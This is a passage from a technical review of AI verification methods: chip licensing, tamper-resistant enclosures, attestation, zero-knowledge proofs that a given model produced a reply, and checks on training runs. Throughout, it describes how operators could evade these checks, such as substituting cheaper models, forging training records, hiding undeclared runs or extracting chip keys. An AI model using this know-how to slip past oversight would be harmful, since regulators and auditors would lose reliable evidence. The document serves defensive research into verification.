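With offline licensing, a chip would do a fixed amount of work and then slow down or stop until it received a new license signed by a regulator. Each license would name one chip and carry a higher number than the last, so the owner couldn't use it twice or on another chip. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a license. Researchers still have to decide what the chip should count. Clock cycles are easy to track but only approximate the amount of AI training. Frequent renewals would give a regulator more control but burden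 operators.

Another idea is to limit how many chips can work together. A manufacturer could assemble a fixed group with fast connections inside it and slow ones to the outside. Alternatively, each chip could check the cryptographic identities of the others and block connections beyond an authorized number. Accelerators often fail, so a fixed group would need a secure way to accept replacements. It is also unclear which component should monitor the connections, because a network card or switch can detect only the devices connected to it.

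Cluster limits may become less useful as developers get better at training over slow connections. O’Gara and colleagues expect this to affect licensing and location checks much less.

These mechanisms would also give somebody power over other people's computers. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave government agencies a way to listen to encrypted calls. It was widely criticized, and few people used it. O'Gara and colleagues take this as a warning, and suggest open designs, sharing data only with the owner's knowledge, and requiring several countries to approve any update. Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system could be abused, but add that a version that only verifies claims would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. That seems a good reason to build verification before enforcement.

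### The proposed research program

An essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a three-year, roughly $30 million program to build a FlexHEG prototype. According to the essay, no company in the industry has the right mix of skills, money and incentives to do the work in time. The government could fund several competing teams, as DARPA, the US defense research agency, does, or public or private funders could set up a nonprofit with a single team and fixed milestones. The aim is a prototype that works in a realistic setting, which industry would then develop into a product. The team would work in the open so that outsiders could look for flaws.

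Petrie and Aarne divide similar work into four projects:

| Project | Main skills | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Hardware engineering, hardware security, data center operations | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | Chip design and analysis | 12–44 |
| Accurate record of each computation | Applied mathematics, firmware engineering | About 24 |
| Automatic checks of that record | Computer science, mathematics | 14 or more |

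These estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the parts. A $30 million budget would provide about $330,000 to $600,000 per person-year, including equipment and chip fabrication, so the proposed sum is plausible. But the enclosure estimate covers only adapting existing methods, such as seals and cameras. The IFP proposal also calls for an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it, which could cost much more.

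### Trusting the manufacturer

Nvidia controls every stage of the H100's attestation. It puts the secret key in the chip, signs the certificates, publishes the expected measurements and decides which keys to revoke. If someone stole its signing keys or a government forced it to misuse them, a fake chip could pass as genuine. Nvidia also keeps much of the firmware secret.

Trask and colleagues point out that the secret code in Intel and AMD processors is the same for every customer, so an operator can't alter it to target one victim. This might reassure an auditor who distrusts a cloud company, but it would do little for a Chinese verifier who suspects that the US government has had a weakness built into every chip.

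Open hardware would help with this problem. FlexHEG's designers want to base the guarantee processor on open security chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Nvidia would not have to publish its GPU designs, because the checks would run on a separate, much simpler chip. Several countries could then inspect that chip's design before agreeing to rely on it.

A published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Inspectors could scan randomly chosen chips and compare them with the design. 300 reliable scans would probably expose a change made to 1 percent of the chips but almost certainly miss one made to one chip in 100,000. Petrie and Aarne also suggest running the same checks on three processors from different manufacturers and using the majority result, so that one bad supplier could not decide the outcome.

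Formal verification, mathematically proving that a design or program meets its specification, could rule out many mistakes. At a May 2026 research meeting described in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how proofs that take less effort could help. O'Gara and colleagues think proving everything would probably be impractical, so engineers should start with the most critical parts. Even a complete proof would cover only the design, and someone could still alter the chip in the factory or afterwards. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, but they take far more computation.

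### When the owner can open the machine

The H100's protections are meant to work even if an attacker controls the server and intercepts traffic between its processors. Gu and colleagues note that the protections don't cover an attacker who opens the chip's package to examine the circuits inside. In a dispute between states, the operator might have a well-equipped laboratory and years of unsupervised access to the chips. If the operator extracted a chip's secret key, it could sign false reports that appear to come from that chip.

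O'Gara and colleagues divide attackers into those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but want to stay hidden, and those who spend a lot and don't care about being discovered. Petrie and Aarne think existing chips may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break them, but they don't think the chips would stop a state.

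Seals and cameras are the quickest protection to add, and most data centers already have cameras. People have reportedly broken some seals from the Cold War, but breaking thousands without anyone noticing would be much harder. A more advanced enclosure has a mesh of fine wires in its walls. Cutting the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the device then erases its keys. The device needs a battery so that this still works during shipping or a power failure.

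An enclosure can also work without a battery by using a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from measurements of tiny irregularities in the enclosure. Damaging the walls changes these measurements, so the device can no longer recover the key.

IBM and Private Machines already sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for physical protection. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, nobody had publicly broken the current models. An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the protective wall. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they could not estimate how much effort each device would take. That matters because an attack that takes a month of laboratory work per chip is tolerable if an operator would need to break 10,000 chips, but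 not if breaking one is enough.

False alarms become a problem in large clusters. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every 100 years, a cluster with 100,000 enclosures would have about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. Inspectors might manage that if they only had to check a seal. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, the operator would lose 1 percent of its chips to false alarms every year.

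### Models that don't fit on one chip

The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights of the largest models take up several terabytes, and 2 terabytes would fill 25 such chips, with no room left for the computation. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype for running safety tests in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud, noted that confidential computing could not yet combine several GPUs.

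Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can extend confidential computing beyond a single GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they encrypt the fast connections between GPUs as well as the connection to the main processor. Nvidia reports very little slowdown in its own tests with the open-weight model Qwen 3.5. But the largest models run across many servers. According to the AViD summary in May, confidential computing was typically not yet practical for these models, and Trask and colleagues list clusters of many servers as their next step.

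### What exists and who builds it

By late 2026, attestation and confidential computing were commercial products, and two auditors had used them to test a company's proprietary model. FlexHEG was much less advanced. Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that measures a chip's power use, but the interlock, the open guarantee processor and an enclosure suited to accelerators were still designs. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks unrealistic because they also estimated that even an easily integrated version would take two to four years.

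Academic and industrial security researchers do much of the basic work. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, needed detailed knowledge of drivers, firmware and encryption for their study. Before coauthoring the O’Gara report, Vincent Immler worked on enclosures that generate their own keys. At the AViD workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of AI hardware, and Quintus Kilbourn of the company Flashbots spoke about open hardware and supply-chain security.

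Startups mostly build on existing chips. A central weakness of the field is that few of its methods have faced a serious attacker, and Lucid Computing addresses this with an H100 test site where an outside team tries to defeat the checks. Tinfoil (2026) describes a "verifiable clean room" for audits much like the Gemini pilot. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on signed records of how a developer trained a model, and Confidential AI is looking for ways to protect models too large for current systems. These jobs draw mainly on cloud software, operating systems and applied cryptography, while work on enclosures needs electronics and materials skills.

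Researchers who want to test tamper protections on accelerators may need help from the companies that design those chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that those who can't get it start with field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

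## Proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting the chipmaker, but until recently they took far too long to compute for large models. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that uses a single H100 to prove that an answer came from a model with 400 billion weights. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (word fragments), according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number when it proves many requests together.

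Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons to want proof of which model produced a reply. A service that routes requests between models might secretly substitute a cheaper one, and an attacker might tamper with the replies. In both cases the text could still look good. Outside evaluators could also use proofs to confirm that the public is getting the model they tested.

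### From weights to a proof

The method has six steps:

1. The provider encodes its weights and publishes a commitment to them.
2. After answering a request, the provider runs the whole text through a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and records the intermediate results.
3. Equations connect these results. If one step multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the products, its equation is *y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂*. The reply is correct if every equation holds for the committed weights.
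4. The provider encodes the record and commits to it too.
5. A hash of the commitments generates random challenges. The provider answers them by revealing a few of the encoded values and showing that they belong to the commitments.
6. The verifier checks these values against the commitments and the equations. It needs the text and the proof, but no GPU and no access to the weights.

The encoding makes it enough to check a few values. If the record contains *n* numbers, the provider treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates its value at 2*n* points. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than *n* points, so changing a single number in the record changes more than half of the encoded values. Checking one randomly chosen value has a better than even chance of finding a difference, and 40 such checks would all miss it less than once in a trillion times. In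 an ordinary log, a random sample that small would almost certainly miss one false number among a billion. Real protocols need further tests, such as checking that the committed values come from a polynomial at all. Cryptographers call this kind of protocol an interactive oracle proof.

Every value the provider reveals could leak a little about the weights, so FlashProve hides these values with random numbers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a rival system from MoonMath.ai that doesn't yet do this. Anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out all the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

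### Why neural networks are expensive to prove

Neural networks do a lot of arithmetic. *NanoZK* (2026) counts more than 100 million multiplications in one pass through GPT-2, a small model from 2019. FlashProve's test model uses about 16 billion parameters for each token, so it does at least 16 billion multiplications per token. An ordinary server discards most intermediate results almost immediately, but a prover has to encode and hash them. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's system records about 600 billion numbers.

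Proof systems handle addition and multiplication well, but a model also uses functions that don't fit easily into equations, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. FlashProve and Sable replace these functions with tables that list an output for every allowed input. The prover then shows that each input-output pair appears in the table. Solberg's 16,384-token example needs about 700 billion such lookups.

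Number formats cause a third problem. GPUs normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as 10 + 5 gives 3 on a 12-hour clock. Engineers therefore have to rewrite the model in whole numbers and specify every rounding step. They also have to keep results from wrapping, because wrapping might make an equation hold in the proof system even though the real sum was wrong. Sable wraps at about 2 billion and needs extra checks to prevent this. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers, which leave more room before results wrap.

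Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes FlashProve's speed to three choices. The test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. FlashProve's computation therefore grows with the size of that part, not with all 400 billion parameters. FlashProve works on finished replies, so it can process all their tokens at once and handle many requests together. It also loads the weights from the server's main memory one portion at a time, so it needs only one 80-gigabyte GPU.

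### What the proofs cost

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen models with 30 to 33 billion parameters |
| Weight format | 4-bit | 8-bit |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time compared with inference | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | About 110 to 500 MB |
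| Time to check it on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two ratios in the table use different baselines. Solberg compared Sable with MoonMath's own whole-number inference software, which takes 2.7 times as long to read a prompt as a standard 8-bit system. Sable's ratio would be considerably higher against the standard system.

Anthropic's baseline was vLLM, a widely used inference program, running an 8-bit version of Maverick on eight H100s. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The overhead rises because a busy server uses its GPUs more efficiently, not because the prover slows down. Doubling the speed of ordinary inference without changing the prover would raise the range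 to roughly 140 to 190 times.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the baseline for the 72-fold ratio is the time vLLM takes to read text. Writing takes more GPU time per token because the model produces tokens one at a time. For a short prompt with a long reply, proving would therefore probably take less than 72 times as much GPU time as the original inference.

FlashProve takes about 9 seconds of H100 time to prove a full 1,024-token request. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that would be less than one cent, though the prover also needs 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of main memory. The low price depends on proving 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes. Proving one request at a time reduces the speed from 111 tokens per second to 17. FlashProve is therefore better suited to checking replies afterwards than to sending a proof with each one.

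### The model in the proof and the model on the server

Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version of Maverick and the ordinary version gave different most likely tokens at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. So the check might fail about once in every 11 to 15 attempts even if a provider honestly served the ordinary model.

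An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but accepts tokens that were not the model's first choice. This makes the check more tolerant of small numerical differences, but the evidence is weaker. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that most chatbots make between likely tokens, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. Sable checks both the random choices and the stopping point.

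A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number model to its customers. MoonMath built software for this, which generated text slightly faster than a standard 8-bit system with a single user but at 79 percent of that system's speed with 32 users. The whole-number models also predicted text less accurately than the originals, although for the two newer Qwen models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than two percentage points.

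Song's FlashProve-Next instead leaves the server's floating-point arithmetic unchanged. The provider commits to the intermediate results, and the proof covers a random sample of small blocks of the computation. Each block passes if its output is within the rounding error that an honest provider's hardware could produce. In Song's tests, all of the roughly 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic from honest runs passed, which suggests that false alarms would be rare.

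Because of this tolerance, FlashProve-Next at its default settings guarantees detection only if rule-breaking accounts for at least half of the compute or half of the tokens. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would take 6.6 times as much proving. Much of the testing used small models, and a proof for one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not finished showing that this faster version of the prover leaks nothing.

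### Proving one response in a thousand

Few providers would pay 70 to 95 times the cost of inference to prove every response. The extra cost is proportional to the fraction of responses proved, so proving one in 1,000 would add 7 to 9.5 percent to the cost of inference.

A service that answers a million requests a day would then produce 1,000 proofs a day. If it had used a cheaper model for a fraction *q* of its replies, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

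*1 − (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰*

If the provider substitutes a cheaper model for 1 percent of replies, the chance of catching at least one substitution in a day is more than 99.99 percent. If it does so for 0.1 percent of replies, the chance is 63 percent in one day and about 99.9 percent in a week. But the chance of catching a single substituted reply is only one in 1,000. Sampling can therefore expose a provider that routinely uses cheaper models, but a customer who needs to verify one important answer should ask for a proof of which model produced it.

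These figures assume that the provider can't predict which replies it will have to prove. It must therefore commit to the prompt, output, version of the weights and any random seed for every reply before anyone chooses the sample. It could do this by hashing an hour's records into one short value and sending that to the verifier. Someone other than the provider, or a public source of randomness, must then choose the sample. A missing proof must count against the provider, since it could otherwise skip replies that would expose it.

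The provider doesn't have to store the intermediate results, because it can recompute them from the text and the weights. A thousand tokens of text take up about 4 kilobytes, so a million replies of that length per day would need around 4 gigabytes. It is harder to ensure that the log is complete, because nobody can select a missing reply for checking. The provider could give customers a receipt with each reply, which they could use to check that the reply is in the log. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions that Anjay Friedman of RAND led a discussion on how to log inputs and outputs securely and comprehensively for this kind of sampling. An auditor who checks the sample would see customers' conversations, unless customers checked their own proofs.

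FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million proved requests. After that, the provider has to make a new one to keep the weights hidden. If the provider proves one in every 1,000 replies, one commitment would last for about 16 billion replies.

### Running the model again

Recomputing a reply takes much less compute than proving it. A verifier who has the weights can repeat a request with about as much compute as the original inference, or less. Proving one reply in every 1,000 adds 7 to 9.5 percent to the compute used for inference, which could instead be used to recompute at least 70 to 95 of those replies.

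Proving which model answered is difficult because a GPU may give two different replies to the same prompt. Part of the variation is deliberate, since chatbots usually choose at random between likely tokens. A verifier can reproduce those choices if the provider has recorded the random seed. The rest comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

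GPUs split long sums among thousands of small processors. The order of addition can depend on the chip's software and on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one ranks higher. Every later token is then generated from a different text. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can also send a token through a different part of the network.

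A verifier can reduce this problem by feeding the logged reply to the model and checking each token given the ones before it, so that one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. The verifier still has to decide how much difference to allow. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg, then at Harvard, presented a prototype that works out which differences the hardware can cause in an honest run and flags tokens that those differences can't explain. This could also help catch an attacker who hides stolen weights in ordinary-looking replies, because it leaves less unexplained variation to hide them in.

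TOPLOC, another system, stores a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, and the verifier checks whether its own results are close enough to the fingerprint. Whole-number arithmetic would remove the rounding problem, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. A provider that adopted a whole-number model for proofs would also make exact recomputation possible.

Song objects that recomputation requires the verifier to have the weights, the full text the model received and the seed, and a customer of a company with secret weights has none of these. The provider could allow recomputation inside a protected environment, but then the verifier must trust the hardware again. Recomputation seems the better choice when both sides accept such an environment. Proofs are worth the extra computation when the public must be able to check, or when the two sides can't agree on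 a chip to trust. Recomputing a training run raises further problems because each step changes the weights that the next one uses.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof connects a reply to a commitment, but the commitment could be to any model, so someone still has to show that it belongs to the model in the advertisement or the safety report. Anyone can check this when the weights are open, by computing the commitment and comparing. If the weights are secret, an auditor could test the model inside a protected environment that also computes the commitment. Even then, the proof wouldn't show whether the model is safe, since a dangerous model's replies can be proved just as easily.

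A proof also doesn't show what else was running. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to confirm that a provider's chips are serving approved models, which would help enforce limits on the pace of AI development. But Song notes that such a proof shows that the provider has a correct record of the computation and doesn't identify the GPU that did it. A data center could prove every reply it sent while training a new model on its other chips, so a regulator would still have to account for the rest of its computing capacity.

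Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda." The prompt and reply together are limited to 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents and most work by AI agents. Raising the limit could take a lot of computation, because the work of relating each token to all earlier ones grows with the square of the text's length. In Sable, that step accounts for about half of the proving work at 16,384 tokens.

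The FlashProve team also warns that Claude helped to build its software and made choices that can be hard to audit. The researchers therefore proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. These proofs apply to the protocol as written in Lean, and the team doesn't guarantee that the paper and the fast programs match that version, so someone has to compare all three by hand. The team also wrote a slower verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test proof. The prover hasn't been checked in this way. A mistake in it shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false reply, but it could leak information about the weights.

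### Who built it

FlashProve has eight authors. The first, Rinberg, presented the recomputation prototype in May as a Harvard researcher and was listed in November as an Anthropic employee, as was Alex Allain. Alessandro Chiesa, Giacomo Fenzi and Guy Weissenberg are at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, and Miranda Christ is at MIT. Rahul Dalal and Ben Mayer took part through Anthropic's fellowship programs.

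The academic cryptographers brought expertise that takes a long time to acquire. Chiesa coauthored the 2016 paper that introduced interactive oracle proofs, and he and Fenzi later worked on faster ways to check the polynomial encoding. Chiesa lists an affiliation with StarkWare, and Dalal lists one with Succinct. Both companies develop zero-knowledge proofs for blockchains, where a short proof can replace rechecking thousands of transactions. Experience in that industry carries over to AI, but someone coming from it would still have to learn how language models work and how to run them efficiently on GPUs.

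Other companies are pursuing the same goal. MoonMath.ai released Sable's code in November. The startup Attestable announced $20 million in early funding in August and said it had made zero-knowledge proofs of inference practical. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable describes its published speeds as early results from a single H100. Song, who works independently, released FlashProve-Next in the same month as FlashProve and ran the first experiments on a gaming graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

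## Checking what a training run did

Proofs of inference deal with a model whose weights stay fixed, but a training run changes them thousands or millions of times. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check such a run without repeating all of it. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Accelerators would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in their memory, developers would keep a record of each run, and inspectors would recompute parts of that record.

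### From a snapshot to a verdict

The procedure has seven steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. Large models don't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only part of the model.
2. The firmware stores a hash of the snapshot where the operator can't change it. The operator keeps the snapshot itself.
3. The developer keeps a record of every run, including the settings, the random seeds, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the verifier hashes of this record.
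4. Inspectors choose chips at random from a registry of owners, examine them for tampering and collect the hashes.
5. The developer has to match each hash to the run that produced the snapshot.
6. The developer loads the record of that run into a small cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. Starting from one checkpoint, the cluster repeats the training up to the next checkpoint and compares its result with the developer's. It does the same for several other segments.
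7. The cluster checks the record against the rules, for example by counting operations or searching the data for prohibited material, and reports only whether the run complied.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. A run of about 10²⁵ operations would need roughly 3,800 H100s at full speed to finish within 30 days. If the operator owns 100,000 chips and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, inspecting about 63 random chips a month would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one snapshot from the run. Detecting a run the size of GPT-3, about 30 times smaller, would take around 24,000 inspections a year instead of 770, so the method suits rules about the largest runs. For a world with 10 million chips, more than five times the stock in 2022, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could do the job, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

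Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems. The firmware would have to find the weights in memory and distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modeling. Hundreds of thousands of accelerators already in use might lack the necessary security features. Above all, nobody had a reliable way to tell a true training record from a false one.

### Recomputing a sample

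Step 6 comes from proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 for settling disputes over who owns a model. The real owner can produce checkpoints from the middle of training, which a thief who copied only the final weights doesn't have. The verifier takes a checkpoint *Wᵢ*, repeats the next *n* training steps and gets a result *W′*. It accepts the segment if *W′* is close enough to the owner's next checkpoint:

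*‖W′ − Wᵢ₊ₙ‖ < ε*

The tolerance *ε* is needed because GPUs round sums differently from run to run, and in training each small difference affects all later steps. Within about a year, other researchers found ways to make false records that passed the original tests. Shavit's problem is harder, because a developer hiding a forbidden run knows the true record and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the run cost.

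Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier recomputes *k* segments chosen at random. Each check misses the false segments with probability *1 − f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

*1 − (1 − f)ᵏ*

If *f* is 1 percent and *k* is 300, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The result doesn't depend on the length of the run. The 300 checks repeat 0.3 percent of the training in a run with 100,000 segments and 30 percent in a run with 1,000. Shorter segments therefore take less computation to check, but they require more checkpoints. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights is 810 gigabytes, and 100,000 of them would fill 81,000 terabytes.

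The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Honest randomness.** As with sampled replies, the developer must commit to the record first and have no influence on the choice.
- **A complete record.** The formula applies only to segments in the record. Leaving a run out altogether doesn't raise *f*.
- **Reproducible arithmetic.** A check must catch every false segment it examines and pass every honest one. If it caught only half of the false segments, the 95 percent would fall to 78 percent. If it wrongly rejected one honest segment in 1,000, about a quarter of honest developers would fail at least one of their 300 checks.

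False alarms also give a cheater an excuse. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends that the parties measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch. Checks can also miss small violations. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it about 3 percent of the time.

### Traces of the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. They noticed that a language model briefly memorizes text it has just trained on. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they measured this as

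*M(d, W) = average loss on unused texts − loss on d*

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so *M* is high when the model predicts *d* unusually well. In an accurate record, *M* jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d* and then slowly declines. If the jump is missing, the model probably didn't train on *d* when the developer says it did.

The main experiments used a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers also tested public models called Pythia, with up to 1 billion weights, whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. Checking 1 percent of the data was enough to expose checkpoints that no real training had produced, and to distinguish honest segments from ones where as little as 5 percent of the declared data had been skipped. These tests would add about 1.3 percent to the run's computation. The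 effect was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker toward the end of training.

The memorization test can't find training data the developer didn't declare, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. Recomputing the affected segment did reveal such data, even when it made up only 5 percent of the segment, but the verifier first had to choose the right segment. Choi and colleagues therefore said their method couldn't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors.

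They also made it harder to invent a plausible record afterwards. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to set the random seed for the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't adjust the data later to fit weights it already has. The developer needs to have all the data, or at least a large batch of it, before training begins. The verifier could also see the data and weights under this method, and the researchers left keeping them secret to later work.

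### A prototype that records every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a newer system on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. A program on the developer's machine makes a short fingerprint of the weights after every update. It hashes the fingerprint together with information about the data and adds the result to a signed chain, which becomes invalid if any entry is changed. The program also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates to check whether they match the declared procedure. If *m* updates are false, it catches at least one with probability *1 − 0.99ᵐ*, so it has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates.

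Training a 2-billion-weight model on two H100s took at most 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory with this system. The system almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough to corrupt the model, including additions that the earlier memorization test often missed. It avoided much of the rounding problem by saving the exact compiled program for each update and rerunning it. A verifier can check the finished chain on one ordinary processor core.

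The practical version works only if the developer cannot alter or imitate the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machine and is protected only by obfuscated code. Liu and Sharma mainly want to help researchers trust each other's published results, and they have opened a public leaderboard for certified runs. The protection seems reasonable for that purpose, but a state that wanted to hide a training run could put far more effort into breaking it.

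### Proving training without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data and weights secret without a trusted cluster. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma say it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If that time grew in proportion to model size, proving one update of a model with 400 billion weights would take about 11 hours.

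Cryptographers can avoid much of this computation by proving something about the finished model instead. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that secret weights reach a stated score on an auditor's text. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the computation needed for such a proof doesn't grow with the number of training steps. But the proof shows only that the developer has a model of that quality, and the developer could have used ten times the permitted computation to train it.

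Enforcing a limit on computation requires evidence about the training run itself. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, and regulators rely on developers to report when they reach it. Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. A model with 405 billion weights does about 2.4 trillion operations per token and reaches the threshold after about 4 trillion tokens.

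In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a proof that includes a running total:

*F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t*

The proof for step *t* is valid only if *F(t)* is still below the declared limit. The number of operations in each step follows from a description of the model that the developer commits to but keeps secret.

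To save time, the design proves only small samples of the computation. The developer commits to intermediate results as the run proceeds, while separate devices on the network cables hash the data passing between servers. An auditor then chooses a step, the developer repeats it on its own GPUs, and the proof covers a random sample of the numbers this produces. If the proof covers 4,605 numbers from a table, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of the table is less than one in 10²⁰.

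The repeated step has to match the original bit for bit. Making training this repeatable slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total slowdown of about 2 to 10 percent for a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the work of making the proofs. A year earlier, Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would increase the cost of training by a factor of about 500,000.

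The new figure is a projection for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. Nobody has yet done this with their method for a model with even a million weights. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs across several data centers, all of which could matter for the most advanced models.

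### Computation outside the main run

Even an exact total for one run can omit much of the computation behind a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on a trillion tokens of synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. The training takes about 4 × 10²³ operations. If the other model has 400 billion weights and uses two operations per weight to write each token, producing that text takes about 8 × 10²³, or nearly twice as much. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises the same problem. Someone has to decide whether to include the computation the larger model used to produce its output, or even the computation used to train it. If many small models learn from the same larger model, including its training each time would count the same operations repeatedly.

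Reinforcement learning is harder both to count and to check. The model attempts a task, and then a program or another model scores the attempt. The developer uses the score to update the weights. Much of the computation goes into making attempts, which looks like ordinary inference. The attempts don't exist when the run starts, so the developer can't commit to them in advance, as Choi and colleagues' method requires. The developer could commit to each batch as it appears, and a verifier could recompute a sample, but this would protect less well against data made to fit a false record.

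The program of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) listed how to account for synthetic data, scoring models and distillation among its research questions. The MIRI working paper argues that totals of operations may not be enough anyway, because they don't show what a developer taught a model to do or how anyone uses it. The system it proposes would collect evidence that can identify every pass through a model, which is much more ambitious than keeping a running total.

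### A second run on the same chips

Like a proof of inference, a true record of one run doesn't show what else the chips did. If a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, H100s that achieve 40 percent of their maximum speed need about 289,000 chip-days to complete it. If the developer claims the chips achieved only 30 percent, the same run appears to need 386,000, which leaves 97,000 chip-days, enough for an undeclared run a third as large. A verifier therefore needs to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

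Shavit proposed starting from the chips and requiring the developer to explain every snapshot the inspectors found, including snapshots from chips it said it had used for something else. This works only if the registry includes every chip that could contribute to a large run. Sensors outside the chips could help detect activity that doesn't match the declared work, as *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) attempts.

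### Leaving no room in memory

A training run also needs memory for its weights. At the AViD workshop in May 2026, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a way to use this fact without replacing data-center hardware, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. The verifier would have the operator fill the chips' memory with known data, and would then ask for parts of it. An operator that could answer promptly would have little memory left for anything else. A proof of erasure uses the same idea to show that the operator has overwritten the memory's previous contents.

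Amodo has tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and measured the main steps on server hardware with H200s. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, a post on the company's blog, describes two stages:

1. **Fill.** The verifier sends a short random seed. The machine uses it to compute a long series of values, each a hash of earlier ones, and writes them into every available part of memory.
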